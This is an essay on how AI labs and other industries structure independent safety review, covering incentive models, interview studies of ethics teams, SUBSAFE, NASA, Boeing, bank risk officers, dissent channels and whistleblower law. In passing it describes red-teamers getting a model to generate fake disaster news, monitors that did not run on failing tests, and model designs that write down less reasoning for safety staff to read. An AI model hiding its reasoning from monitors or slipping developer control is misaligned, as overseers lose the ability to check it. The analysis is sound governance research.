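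Approval rights can have a similar effect. *Financial Risk Management*, by Landier, Sraer and Thesmar, describes a bank where a trader proposes an investment and a risk manager can refuse it. In a lab, a deployment manager might propose a bold launch or a limited one. Suppose the evidence favors the limited launch and is right 75% of the time, so the limited launch has a 75% chance of success and the bold one 25%. Suppose also that the manager loses nothing personally if a launch fails. With no reviewer, she will propose the bold launch if its success is worth more than three times as much to her as the limited launch's success (0.75 ÷ 0.25).

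The limited launch is three times as likely to succeed as the bold one. If a safety reviewer is also three times as likely to approve it, the manager will propose the bold launch only if its success is worth more than nine times as much to her. The reviewer's power to reject a launch influences what she proposes even if the reviewer never uses it.

This protection can fail in several ways:

- If the manager's bonus makes a bold success worth ten times as much to her, she proposes it anyway.
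- If the reviewer also gains twice as much from a bold success as from a limited one, he becomes more lenient, and the figure of nine falls to 4.5.
- If the evidence is right only 60% of the time, the figure falls to 2.25.
- The manager may offer the reviewer something in return. Landier and colleagues give the example of a trader who can offer a risk manager a lucrative career move. A safety reviewer who hopes for a job in product development has a similar reason to be lenient.

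Some evidence from real companies suggests that independent colleagues are useful. In *Bottom-Up Corporate Governance*, Landier, Sraer and Thesmar (2005) counted top executives as independent if they had joined before the current chief executive took over. Firms with a smaller share of independent executives tended to be less profitable. Profit is a poor measure of safety, though, and the link may not be causal, since a new chief executive at a struggling firm may well replace the old team.

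### What staff describe in interviews

Interviews with people who work on AI ethics can't test these models, but they describe many of the same pressures.

Ali, Christin and colleagues interviewed 25 people for *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), including four who worked in machine learning without specialising in ethics. Most described product teams as agreeable. Conflict arose when a recommendation threatened a launch date, which leaders often set to beat investors' expectations. Companies also had "North Star" metrics, the main figures they wanted to improve, such as revenue or monthly users. Promotions depended on meeting deadlines and raising these figures, so an employee who stalled a product out of caution could damage her own career. This resembles the problem Holmstrom and Milgrom described.

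The metrics also affected what counted as evidence. A former intern at a company that depended on user engagement had to show that leaving a harmful feature alone would cost the company more money than slowing people down. He never saw strong enough evidence. Engineers given tools for measuring fairness often wanted to know what score they had to reach, and there wasn't always a sensible answer.

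Because ethics staff had little authority, they relied on personal relationships, which reorganisations kept breaking up. One intern had three bosses in three months. Ali and colleagues contacted ten product managers they knew at large technology companies. Of the six who replied, only one had heard of a responsible AI or AI ethics team at their company. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that many disputes never happen because product and ethics teams never meet.

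Some companies didn't pay for responsible AI work at all. For *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2021), Rakova and colleagues interviewed 26 people from 19 organisations in late 2019. Eleven of them were volunteering time outside their official jobs. One interviewee said many volunteers struggled to fit the work into their performance reviews. In several cases, a company created a full-time team only after volunteers had investigated possible bias in models it was about to deploy. Bad publicity was the most common reason for companies to act.

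The 26 people Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed in 2023 had more influence over measuring problems than over fixing them. Measurement rarely interferes with a product team's goals, whereas a fix may remove a feature or delay a launch. One team got a fairness metric into its company's system for comparing product versions. "Getting it included is one thing, having people take action on it is another," a participant said. Even measurement could be difficult. One interviewee's team had to write scripts to collect data from its own company's product because the product team hadn't provided a way to test the version customers used.

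In one dispute over a generative AI product, ethics staff wanted to restrict certain sensitive inputs and outputs. The product team refused because it saw the feature as an important selling point, but it accepted stricter limits in other parts of the system. That looks like the logrolling that negotiation theorists recommend, except that the product team decided which concessions to make.

Ethics staff usually got changes made by presenting a concern as something the company already cared about:

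- Regulation worked best. One participant said that a single lawyer who called something a legal requirement could override any amount of disagreement from executives.
- Product quality also worked, and some staff avoided moral language altogether. One of the people Ali and colleagues interviewed rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" with product teams and offered to help them make a better product.
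- A crisis gave ethics staff unusual power for a short time. Product teams cooperated more during elections or public unrest, and one engineer turned an emergency fix into a longer project.

These arguments also pushed ethics teams, like the engineer with the bonus, towards work their employer would reward. Some staff whose teams had moved towards legal compliance complained that they had too few resources left to explain models' decisions or give users more control. Others struggled to justify work that would help only a small group of users.

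Urgency also caused problems. Before publicly demonstrating its main new products, one company introduced a list of blocked terms that broke other systems. Two interviewees also said that people at their companies had known about certain problems with generative AI before release but did not prioritize fixing them until they reached the news.

### How much of this applies to frontier labs?

Most of this evidence is from before 2025 and concerns companies that sold software, ran social networks or did consulting. Newer research only partly fills the gap. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies published up to August 2025. It found that companies had become more aware of the issues and the work more professional, but staff still lacked training and organisational support. Interviews were the main method, and only two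 studies ran controlled experiments. The review also lists frontier labs such as OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind among the places researchers still need to study.

*Organization Matters* (2025) comes closer to the work of a lab's safety team, and it includes a clear example of managers who hired people to find problems and then didn't want them found. The study is based on interviews in China with 17 people who did or closely followed red teaming, which means attacking a model to find its weaknesses. One worked for an outside firm that companies hire to test their models. His team got a model to produce fake news of weather disasters, and the leadership at first thought this might be useful for promotion on social media. Later the leaders angrily ordered the team to stop its attacks because they wanted the defenders to win. This is a single account, and more than half the study's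 participants had under a year of experience.

Two recent papers discuss frontier labs directly, but they mainly offer arguments. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that developers have a conflict of interest, including pressure on safety teams to narrow their tests or approve a model early to meet a launch date. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that lab managers probably give too much weight to short-term revenue, and that startups with large losses also worry about survival. It cites the *Washington Post*'s report on GPT-4o's week of testing, so it doesn't independently confirm that story.

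Holden Karnofsky's account of the pressure at Anthropic may be the best first-hand evidence from a frontier lab. He traced that pressure to the company's own policy rather than to bonuses or promotions.

Unlike the companies in the older studies, frontier labs publish capability thresholds and can face penalties in California for ignoring their frameworks. This could help safety staff, because they can more often use the legal argument that worked best in Ahlawat and colleagues' interviews. But labs now release models so quickly that launch pressure may be worse.

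### Joint targets, required reviews and executive sponsors

Companies in these studies tried three main ways of improving matters, and each had costs.

Some ethics teams agreed with product teams on targets that both had to meet, which helped the ethics teams get consistent cooperation. Ahlawat and colleagues recommend putting such goals into whatever system the product team already uses. One of Ali and colleagues' interviewees was advised early on that persuading the chief executive to adopt an ethics goal as a North Star metric would change everything.

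But a joint target has to measure something, so it has the same problem as the engineer's bonus. If the target is the number of safety tests per quarter, both teams will be tempted to choose quick ones. Because product teams planned only a few months ahead, ethics staff also had to divide long projects into short pieces, which is hard to do when a project produces nothing useful for two years.

A joint target can also make a reviewer less independent. If safety staff share a target for launching on time, they gain from approving the launch, which lowers the figure of nine in the earlier example. So joint targets suit people who design safeguards better than people who judge whether those safeguards are good enough.

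Compulsory reviews depend less on product teams' goodwill than voluntary ones do. At some companies, ethics reviews were voluntary at first, and ethics staff had to chase product teams to take part. The reviews later became compulsory with leaders' support, and one company added them to its existing checks on privacy, accessibility and security. Senior leaders seemed to read the review documents closely and sometimes suspected that a team had selected favourable data. Teams had to make essential changes before release but could postpone others. This reduced delays, but it meant releasing products with known faults.

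Timing affects how much a review can change. A few of the people Ali and colleagues interviewed worked at companies that required an assessment at the start of a project and sent sensitive cases to a committee. They mostly liked this system, but it was rare. Elsewhere, teams often asked for advice after they had trained the model, when a major change would threaten the launch.

Reviews also take time and paperwork, and a team can complete all the paperwork without improving the product. As a check, Ahlawat and colleagues suggest counting how often a company approves an update despite a failed test. A lab could do the same for its safety tests.

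Executive sponsors can get results faster than a new procedure can. Ahlawat and colleagues' interviewees described sponsors who provided staff and money for expensive work such as new datasets, and supported ethics teams in arguments with product leaders. But a sponsor has to use their influence on someone else's problem. A former engineer told Ali and colleagues that sometimes no vice president would defend the ethics team if it got in the way of a colleague's launch.

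Support of this kind can also disappear. Several of the people Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed lost their jobs in layoffs, some before the study and some after their interviews. OpenAI's superalignment team seems to have suffered from losing Ilya Sutskever's support. A sponsor may therefore do the most good by making a review compulsory while they still can.

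## How have other industries settled comparable disputes, and did it work?

Other organisations have also had one group that wants to go ahead and another that wants more checks. David Robinson has called for AI labs to work more like the nuclear industry, and the US Navy, NASA, Boeing and large banks have all tried giving the people who do the checking some independence. Their experience suggests that this helps only if the independence covers money and careers as well as job titles. Researchers have also studied how departments argue, mostly in ordinary companies.

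### The Navy's submarine safety programme

In April 1963 the nuclear submarine USS Thresher sank during a deep test dive, killing all 129 people aboard. The Navy never established the exact cause, but it thinks a pipe joint failed and flooded the engine room. Thresher had about 3,000 joints of the same type. During its last shipyard visit, inspectors were allowed to test joints only if the testing didn't delay the vessel. They tested 145 and found that 14% were substandard. If the others were similar, the submarine had more than 400 bad joints.

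Two months later the Navy created SUBSAFE, a programme with one narrow purpose: keeping water out of submarines and making sure they can surface if it gets in. Rear Admiral Paul Sullivan, who was responsible for its technical requirements, described it to Congress in his *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan* (2003). SUBSAFE divides authority among three separate offices:

- Programme managers oversee construction and maintenance. They answer for cost and schedule as well as for following the rules.
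- The technical authority sets the requirements and decides whether to allow exceptions.
- The safety and quality assurance office audits the work.

Before a submarine's sea trials, the programme manager presents the evidence to a senior official, with representatives of the other two offices present. Any of them can stop the process until someone resolves the problem. A second review follows the trials, before the submarine can operate without restrictions. Work without proper records is not accepted, even if it was done well.

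Between 1915 and 1963 the Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat, an average of one every three years. It has lost only one since, USS Scorpion in 1968, which had no SUBSAFE certification.

This comparison somewhat overstates the programme's effect. Only three of the 16 submarines sank after the Second World War, so the rate had already fallen to about one every six years. The Navy also started SUBSAFE just after a disaster, so almost any later period would look better. But even at that lower rate, the Navy would have lost six or seven submarines by the time Sullivan testified. SUBSAFE probably accounts for some of the difference.

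It's less clear how much credit the three-way split deserves. The safety office didn't become independent until 1985, so its independence can't explain the first two decades of the record. Strict requirements, audits and good paperwork may have mattered more. Around 1985, reviewers also found that success had made people complacent and that some had begun to treat the standards as goals rather than requirements.

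Scorpion is also harder to discount than the Navy suggests. Sullivan testified that the evidence pointed to causes SUBSAFE wouldn't have addressed. But NAVSEA, the Navy command that runs the programme, says the submarine sank "for unknown reasons", and if the cause is unknown, nobody can be sure SUBSAFE wouldn't have addressed it. According to an account in the Congressional Record (1999), Scorpion had received a reduced overhaul, and leaking valves limited it to 300 feet, 200 feet less than the SUBSAFE restrictions allowed. Whatever sank it, the Navy was still sending out submarines that its new programme hadn't certified. OpenAI had a similar gap in coverage in July 2026, when its monitors didn't run on the tests that went wrong.

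A lab could copy the separation of powers fairly easily. The system can also cope with rules that are still developing, since the Navy changed its SUBSAFE criteria 37 times in the first 11 years, roughly once every three and a half months. That matters for a lab because its safety requirements, unlike water pressure, can be out of date within months. The bigger difficulty is checking compliance, because an inspector can test a pipe joint but nobody has an equally good test for whether a model will deceive its users.

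### NASA before and after Columbia

NASA had safety offices too, but they depended on the programme they were checking. In February 2003 the space shuttle Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth, killing seven astronauts, because a piece of foam had hit its wing during launch. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) describes the safety staff involved in the mission as "largely silent".

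The shuttle programme bought safety services from NASA's centres, so it paid the experts who were supposed to challenge it. One manager represented a centre, the shuttle programme and headquarters at the same time, and had to give an independent assessment of his own activities. The programme also controlled exceptions to technical requirements. It tracked 4,222 hazards that could destroy the shuttle and kill its crew, and had granted waivers for 3,233 of them (77%). More than a third of those waivers had gone ten years without review.

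While Columbia was in orbit, engineers asked for pictures of the wing, and managers refused. The engineers then had to prove that the shuttle was in danger without the pictures that might have proved it. AI labs have sometimes done better, as when OpenAI treated Astra as dangerous because it couldn't rule the danger out.

NASA had received repeated warnings about its safety offices. After the shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, a presidential commission recommended an independent safety office with direct authority. NASA created an office at headquarters but didn't give it that authority, and the programmes and centres still funded safety staff. Reviewers criticised the safety offices' lack of independence in 1990 and again in 1999. In 2002 a task force suggested giving an independent safety group one of three "keys" needed for every launch, which would have let the group stop any launch.

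The Columbia board considered the Navy's system a better model. It recommended a technical authority with its own funding from headquarters, no responsibility for cost or schedule, and the sole power to grant waivers. Board member Stephen Turcotte said the programme "should not be deciding its own margins," according to journalist Graham Warwick.

The board also cited the Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit that independently checks rockets for the US Air Force. Launches in the Air Force programme failed 2.9% of the time, compared with 14.6% in the commercial sector. The rockets and budgets may also have differed, so independent checking may not explain the whole gap. The board warned that extra layers of protection make an organisation more complex and can cause failures of their own.

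NASA created technical authorities outside the programmes' chain of command. Reviewers judged that NASA had met 12 of the 15 recommendations due before the shuttle flew again in July 2005, according to the news site BTW Media, but the shuttle shed another large piece of foam on that flight.

The new arrangement didn't give safety staff the final decision. In 2006 NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both opposed launching the next mission until engineers redesigned another part of the fuel tank's foam. The agency's head, Michael Griffin, overruled them. They accepted his decision because the crew could wait on the International Space Station for rescue if foam damaged the shuttle. The mission ended safely. A lab can sometimes make a dispute easier to settle in the same way, by releasing a model in a form it can quickly withdraw. This wouldn't work for a model whose weights (the numbers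 that make it run) are already public.

NASA flew the shuttle 22 times after Columbia without losing another crew, but this is weak evidence that the reforms worked. NASA had lost two shuttles in its first 113 flights. If the risk had stayed the same, the chance of 22 safe flights in a row would still have been about two in three. Labs will have the same problem if they judge a new safety structure by a year or two without a catastrophe.

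### Boeing's delegated inspectors

Boeing resembles an AI lab more than the Navy or NASA does, because it has a commercial rival and customers waiting for deliveries. It also does some of its own safety approval, because the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) authorises certain Boeing employees to inspect and certify aircraft on the agency's behalf. They are supposed to represent the regulator, but Boeing pays and promotes them.

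Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. Congressional investigators obtained an internal survey from November 2016, at the height of certification work on the aircraft. More than 520 people in Boeing's certification unit took part. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), 39% of the authorised employees who responded thought they had experienced undue pressure, and four in five of those had experienced it more than once.

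Dennis Muilenburg, then Boeing's chief executive, pointed out that 97% understood how to report such pressure. Another executive mentioned training for managers and audits by the FAA. But knowing how to report pressure is of limited use if doing so can damage your career. Claims Journal's *FAA Proposes Fine of $1.25M on Boeing for Pressuring Workers* (2020) reports that the FAA alleged Boeing managers had harassed inspectors to work faster and threatened to replace them. The FAA also alleged that Boeing had refused to interview a highly qualified manager for a promotion because the manager had reported undue pressure.

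The survey measured what people believed, and it has no comparable figure from another manufacturer. The report, written by the committee's Democratic staff, is openly hostile to Boeing. Still, the problem seems to have continued after the scandal. The FAA (2025) found that, between September 2023 and February 2024, a Boeing employee pressed an authorised colleague to approve a 737 MAX so that the company could keep to its delivery schedule. The colleague had already determined that the aircraft didn't meet the standards. The FAA proposed fines of about $3.1 million for this and hundreds of other violations, far less than the price of one aircraft.

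Delegation can also keep information from the regulator. Business Jet Traveler reports that in 2016 an authorised employee raised concerns inside Boeing but didn't pass them to the FAA, and that the design didn't change enough. Investigators for the Senate Commerce Committee describe a similar conflict at the engine maker GE, where an engineer had to test engines for the FAA while preparing them to pass.

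An exchange at Boeing in 2018 illustrates why a system that works for the Navy's submarines may not work for a business. Ed Pierson, a senior manager at the company's 737 factory and a former naval officer, urged his boss to halt production because exhausted staff were skipping procedures. He said the military would stop in such a situation. By Pierson's account, the boss replied, "The military is not a profit-making organization." Boeing kept increasing production. The committee found no evidence that the factory problems caused either crash.

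Under the White House accord, labs agreed to hire external auditors. An auditor who depends on a lab for next year's contract is in much the same position as a Boeing inspector hoping for promotion. It would help if someone other than the lab chose the auditor, or if the auditor reported concerns directly to a government body. These changes might still not be enough. According to Michigan Public (2025), federal investigators attributed the 2024 accident in which a panel blew out of a 737 MAX partly to the FAA's own ineffective inspections and audits.

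### Risk managers at banks

Banks provide the best statistical evidence, because there are many of them and their losses are easy to measure. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (Ellul and Yerramilli, 2012), two economists studied 72 large US bank companies, which held 78% of the banking system's assets at the end of 2007. They scored each bank every year from 1994 to 2009 on six features:

- whether it had a chief risk officer
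- whether that person was an executive officer
- whether that person was among the five best-paid executives
- how that person's pay compared with the chief executive's
- whether the directors' risk committee included an independent member with financial experience
- whether the committee met more often than average

The economists used a statistical method to combine the six into one index. They then compared it with tail risk, the average fall in a bank's share price on the worst 5% of trading days in a year. The average fall was 4.7%.

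When a bank's index was one standard deviation higher (roughly a typical difference between banks), its tail risk the following year was between 5.4% and 13.2% lower, depending on the method. This is a useful but modest reduction, which would turn the average fall of 4.7% into about 4.4% or 4.1%. Banks with a higher index before the financial crisis also had fewer bad loans and higher profits during 2007 and 2008. They seemed to hold fewer risky mortgage securities too, but this difference was no longer statistically significant after the economists allowed more fully for bank size.

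Cautious bosses may both avoid dangerous trades and appoint strong risk managers, in which case the risk managers needn't have reduced the risk themselves. The economists found some support for this explanation. Banks that did badly in the Russian financial crisis of 1998 didn't strengthen their risk management more than other banks did afterwards, which suggests that their attitude to risk was fairly fixed.

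Ellul and Yerramilli dealt with this by comparing each bank with itself in other years, which removes any permanent difference in caution. The link remained, and this comparison produced the larger figure of 13.2%. A bank might still become more cautious and change both things at once. Further tests suggested this couldn't explain the whole result, although the economists admit the two explanations are very hard to separate.

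The same objection applies to the Navy, where the loss of Thresher probably made everyone more careful regardless of the formal structure, and it will also apply to labs. If a lab whose directors can block a release has fewer accidents, the reason may be that its leaders were cautious enough to accept a veto. Even then, a formal structure could be worth having, because it may outlast those leaders.

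We can learn little from job titles alone. Only 40% of the banks had a chief risk officer in 1994, and all of them did by 2008, but the crisis still happened. The other five features are more informative. At AI labs, outsiders could ask whether the head of safety is an executive officer and among the five best-paid, whether the directors' safety committee includes people who understand the technology, and how often it meets. Publicly traded US companies have to disclose the pay of their five best-paid executives, so some of this information would be public for any lab that lists its shares in the US.

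### How much of this fits an AI lab?

The industries differ from AI labs in ways that affect how well an independent safety function can work.

| Setting | Main hazards | Who approves use? | How often are there new decisions? | What counts as failure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Submarines | Well known | The Navy | A few times a year | A submarine sinks |
| Space shuttle | Mostly known, sometimes dismissed | NASA | A few times a year | Loss of shuttle or crew |
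| Airliners | Mostly known | FAA, partly through the maker's staff | Every aircraft; new designs take years | A crash |
| Banks | Partly known | The bank, under supervision | Every day | Large losses |
| AI labs | Partly unknown | Mostly the lab | Every few weeks or months | Disputed |

SUBSAFE, the US Navy's submarine safety program, has the most impressive record, but submarines are among the least similar to AI models. Banks are a closer match because they also make decisions quickly and face changing hazards, and the measured benefit there was much smaller. It therefore seems reasonable to expect an independent safety function to reduce a lab's risks somewhat, but not to match SUBSAFE's record.

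The most serious difference may be that AI labs have no agreed measure of failure. A submarine that sinks has clearly failed, but if a model helps someone plan an attack, the lab can say that the person would have managed without it. Safety staff therefore have fewer clear failures to learn from, and executives can more easily dispute what the failures mean.

### Conflict between departments

Independence lets people object, but the organisation still has to decide how to respond. *Organization and Environment* (1967), Paul Lawrence and Jay Lorsch's classic study of this problem, compared ten companies making plastics, packaged food and containers. Departments in the plastics companies thought very differently from one another. Researchers might plan years ahead, while production managers worried about the next few days.

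The most successful plastics companies had departments that differed a lot and still worked together well. Their managers were more likely to discuss a disagreement openly and work through it than to smooth it over or let the stronger side force a decision. These companies also relied on people whose job was to link departments, and who had influence because colleagues respected their knowledge.

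Labs resemble the plastics companies more than the container makers, whose products and markets changed slowly. The study is therefore a reason for caution about placing safety staff inside research, as OpenAI did in July 2026, because they may start thinking like researchers. But the study covered only ten companies, and companies may find it easier to discuss disagreements openly when business is going well.

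William Souder's *Managing Relations Between R&D and Marketing in New Product Development Projects* (1988) covered 289 projects. Relations between R&D and marketing were harmonious in about 41% of projects and severely bad, with distrust or a lack of respect, in about 39%. About 13% of the harmonious projects failed commercially, compared with 68% of those with severe problems.

Some of that gap may exist because people blame each other after a failure. Souder's measure also suits a deployment team better than a safety team. If safety staff delay a dangerous product and a competitor takes the market, the project counts as a commercial failure even though the delay was right.

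In about 6% of the projects Souder studied, the two departments were "too-good friends" who enjoyed working together so much that they stopped challenging each other and missed problems. This category is especially relevant to labs because an executive who judges a safety team by how well it gets on with everyone could easily encourage the same behavior.

### Arguments about work and arguments about people

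Psychologists distinguish task conflict, which is disagreement about the work, from relationship conflict, which is personal friction. In *Task Versus Relationship Conflict, Team Performance, and Team Member Satisfaction* (2003), Carsten De Dreu and Laurie Weingart combined earlier studies and found that both kinds were associated with worse team performance, although many textbooks had claimed that moderate task conflict improves it. The correlations were −0.23 for task conflict and −0.22 for relationship conflict, where 0 means no link and −1 a perfect negative one. Squaring them shows that each kind accounted for only about 5% of the variation in performance.

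Frank de Wit, Lindred Greer and Karen Jehn revisited the subject in *The Paradox of Intragroup Conflict* (2012), which combined 116 studies of 8,880 groups. Groups with more relationship conflict still tended to have worse results, but task conflict had almost no overall link with performance. That link was more favourable in top management teams, in studies that measured decision quality or financial results, and in groups where arguments about the work didn't tend to come with personal ones.

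A release decision meets the first two conditions fairly well, since senior people make it and its quality is what matters. The third depends on how the lab runs the argument. Agreeing on the evidence and the decision-maker beforehand probably helps, because a tester who objects is then applying a rule rather than attacking a colleague's launch. De Wit and colleagues also found that process conflict, which concerns who does what, was associated with worse results. The dispute at OpenAI over whether GPT-4 Turbo needed a safety review was a process conflict.

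These correlations don't show that conflict causes poor results, because a team that is already failing has more to argue about. Also, most of the studies looked at conflict within one team, where people usually share a goal. Disputes between a safety team and a deployment team may be harder to keep impersonal, since each team's success can depend on the other giving way.

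## What can staff do when they lose the argument?

A tester who wanted six more weeks may see the launch go ahead on time anyway. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that people in this position can leave, which he called exit, or stay and object, which he called voice. Loyalty affects the choice, because people who feel attached to an organisation put off leaving and may use the time to argue.

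Hirschman noticed that when some people leave an institution (exit), complaints from those who stay (voice) can become less effective. When a public school gets worse, the parents who care most about education are often the first to move their children to a private school, so the public school loses the people who would have complained most effectively. Labs face a similar problem, since the researchers most worried about safety have the strongest reason to resign.

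### Dissent channels in government

Some US agencies have a dissent channel, a formal route for staff to contest a decision and receive a reasoned answer. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, distinguishes channels that only report a disagreement to leaders from those that try to resolve it. She thinks the most instructive model for AI may be the Differing Professional Opinions process at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects American nuclear plants. It works roughly like this:

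1. An engineer who can't settle a disagreement informally writes down the decision she disputes, her own view, and what could happen if the agency ignores it.
2. The agency appoints a panel of three. Ideally they know the subject and work outside her chain of command. She can suggest one of them.
3. The panel studies the evidence and reports to a senior manager, who decides and explains the decision in writing.
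4. If she still disagrees, she can appeal to a higher official.

An engineer who fears for her career can stay anonymous by having a surrogate represent her.

The State Department's Dissent Channel, which dates from the Vietnam War, is simpler. A diplomat who disagrees with a policy sends a message to the department's Policy Planning Staff. They acknowledge it, pass it to the Secretary of State and other senior officials, and write a reply, normally within 60 working days. There is no panel or appeal. In July 2021, 23 staff at the US embassy in Kabul used the channel to warn that the Afghan government could soon collapse, which it did a month later. The warning had reached the Secretary, but the channel did not require anyone to act on it.

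Hastings-Woodhouse observes that agencies tend to use the more demanding channel for technical disputes. This makes sense because a panel of three experts can judge whether a test was sound but has no special authority on how much risk is worth taking. A lab could therefore send factual disputes to such a panel and disputes about values to its directors.

Neither process would be fast enough for many launches, since an NRC case can take months and a tester may have only a week. For a hypothetical government AI project, Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that any member of the technical staff should be able to halt a training run immediately, just as any Toyota production worker can stop the line. The person would have to justify the halt within about an hour, and longer pauses would need approval from increasingly senior people. She acknowledges that somebody could abuse this power to sabotage the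 project, but a false alarm would cause only a short delay.

Most agencies prohibit retaliation against staff who use these channels, but according to Hastings-Woodhouse it has occasionally happened, and fear of it has often kept people silent.

### Reporting routes inside the labs

In 2024 OpenAI said it had an anonymous "integrity hotline", according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). Anthropic's 2024 policy let staff anonymously report violations of its safety framework to the Responsible Scaling Officer. The officer also had a say in releases, and staff could take complaints about the officer to the board.

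California has required large developers to have an internal process for anonymous reports since January 2026. Under the text of the law published by FindLaw, the company must give the person who made the report a monthly update on its investigation and what it has done in response. It must also share reports and responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, excluding any officer or director accused in the report.

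This falls short of a full dissent channel because the law doesn't require an independent panel, a reasoned decision or an appeal. The channel also covers only catastrophic dangers and violations of the state's AI law, so a tester who thinks a launch is merely careless may have no right to use it.

Labs may also struggle to find neutral people for a panel. Hastings-Woodhouse would use internal auditors. But *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published frameworks of 12 AI companies, and seven scored zero on involving internal auditors. This is only a rough indication, because a company may have auditors whom its framework doesn't mention.

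The labs don't appear to publish how many reports they receive or how they resolve them. The cases we know about come mostly from people who fell out with their employer. For example, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher at OpenAI, sent the board a memo after a major security incident, arguing that the company needed better protection against spies. He said that human resources gave him an official warning for doing so, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8*. OpenAI later dismissed him but denied that his concerns were the reason. If his account is right, going to the directors was risky even though they ranked above the managers he was criticising.

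### Speaking publicly

Staff who can't win the argument inside the company can try to speak outside it. Until 2024, OpenAI made this expensive. When Daniel Kokotajlo left that year, the company asked him to sign a non-disparagement agreement, a lifelong promise not to criticise it. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that he refused, although this put nearly $2 million of his vested shares at risk. Employees have already earned their vested shares, so OpenAI was threatening to take back past pay. It abandoned the terms after reporters exposed them.

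Kokotajlo described subtler pressure on people who stayed. He told Fortune that staff who tried to publish research about the risks of artificial general intelligence faced a "chilling effect", and that the communications and lobbying departments had gained influence over what was suitable to publish.

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees, 11 from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, signed an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". The letter, which VentureBeat reprinted, asked AI companies to make four commitments:

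- They would not use contracts to stop people from criticising them over risks.
- They would create an anonymous route to the board, regulators and an independent organisation with relevant expertise.
- They would support a culture of open criticism, as long as staff protected trade secrets.
- They would not retaliate against people who went public after other routes had failed.

Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* criticized the signatories for calling the company reckless without giving many details. The criticism is fair, because readers couldn't judge whether the danger was real. But the signatories were complaining that confidentiality agreements prevented them from giving such details. An independent body that could read secret evidence would have helped both sides. It is also the part of the letter that California's law most clearly leaves out.

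### What the law protects

Ordinary whistleblower laws often protect people who report crimes or other violations. Sayidali and colleagues point out that these laws didn't help in 2024 because the dangers that worried staff weren't yet illegal. California's SB 53, which also requires labs to follow their published safety frameworks, partly fills this gap. The table compares it with a bill before the US Congress and with European law.

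| | California's SB 53 | Federal bill | EU whistleblower directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since January 2026 | Pending in November 2026 | In force; has covered the EU's AI Act since August 2026 |
| Who has protection? | Employees, but only some can report dangers that break no law | Current and former employees, and contractors | Employees, contractors, former staff, job applicants, and relatives at risk of retaliation at work |
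| What can they report? | Catastrophic risks and violations of the law | Security weaknesses, violations of federal law, and failures to deal with a specific danger | Violations of EU law, including the AI Act |
| To whom? | State attorney general, federal authorities, or people in the company who can act | Federal officials, Congress, or people in the company who can act | The company or public authorities; the public in limited cases |

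LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains whom the Californian law protects. All employees are protected when they report violations of the law, such as a company misleading the public about catastrophic risks. But only "covered employees", whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, are protected when they report a danger that breaks no law. This group probably includes most safety staff, though a court may have to decide. The law does not protect contractors, even though labs often hire them to test models.

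The danger must also be large and of the right kind. It must be a foreseeable risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of the following:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human supervision
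- escape the control of its developer or user

A cyberattack directed by a person doesn't count, however large it is. A fault that could kill hundreds of people one at a time doesn't count either, because no single incident would be big enough.

If a covered employee sues for retaliation, she must first show that her report more likely than not contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by the stricter standard of "clear and convincing" evidence, that it would have done the same thing anyway for legitimate reasons. This helps employees, because the company knows much more than they do about why it acted. A court can also temporarily block the punishment, and must consider the effect on colleagues who might speak up.

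The state's fine for retaliation is only $10,000, which OpenAI took in about every eight seconds at its August 2026 rate of revenue. A lawsuit for damages is a more serious threat. LawAI also doubts that reporting a danger would achieve much if nobody has broken the law, because the attorney general would have no clear mandate to intervene.

The federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would help contractors and people outside California. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 and tried to speed it through the Senate in September 2026, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). The European directive is the only one of the three that clearly protects some people who go to the press. They generally need to have tried official routes first, or have good reason to think the danger is urgent or those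 routes won't work. The directive is unlikely to help most staff in San Francisco.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around 1 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The fullest account is a *Wall Street Journal* investigation, reprinted in *Hindustan Times* as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*.

The dispute began over model designs that would reason for longer but write down less, which people at several labs discussed over the summer. Current models write out much of their reasoning, and safety staff read it for signs of trouble. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the nonprofit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid these designs. Balesni wrote a similar proposal inside OpenAI and discussed it with colleagues, a senior executive and a board member. He said that OpenAI had authorised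 him to speak to Greenblatt, and that he removed company secrets before sharing the proposal.

On 1 September the news site The Information reported that GPT-6 Astra used a new technique that revealed less of the model's thinking. OpenAI's chief scientist called the report confused, but the company started looking for a leaker. According to Balesni, investigators suspected Greenblatt of passing information to the press and asked to see the researchers' messages with him. Some of the messages had been set to disappear. OpenAI dismissed all three researchers about a week after it examined their phones.

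OpenAI says the three safety researchers it fired broke clear rules on handling sensitive information, and that it didn't fire them for raising safety concerns. In a statement quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company said its investigation had found a serious breach beyond what the researchers had described publicly, but it didn't say what the breach was.

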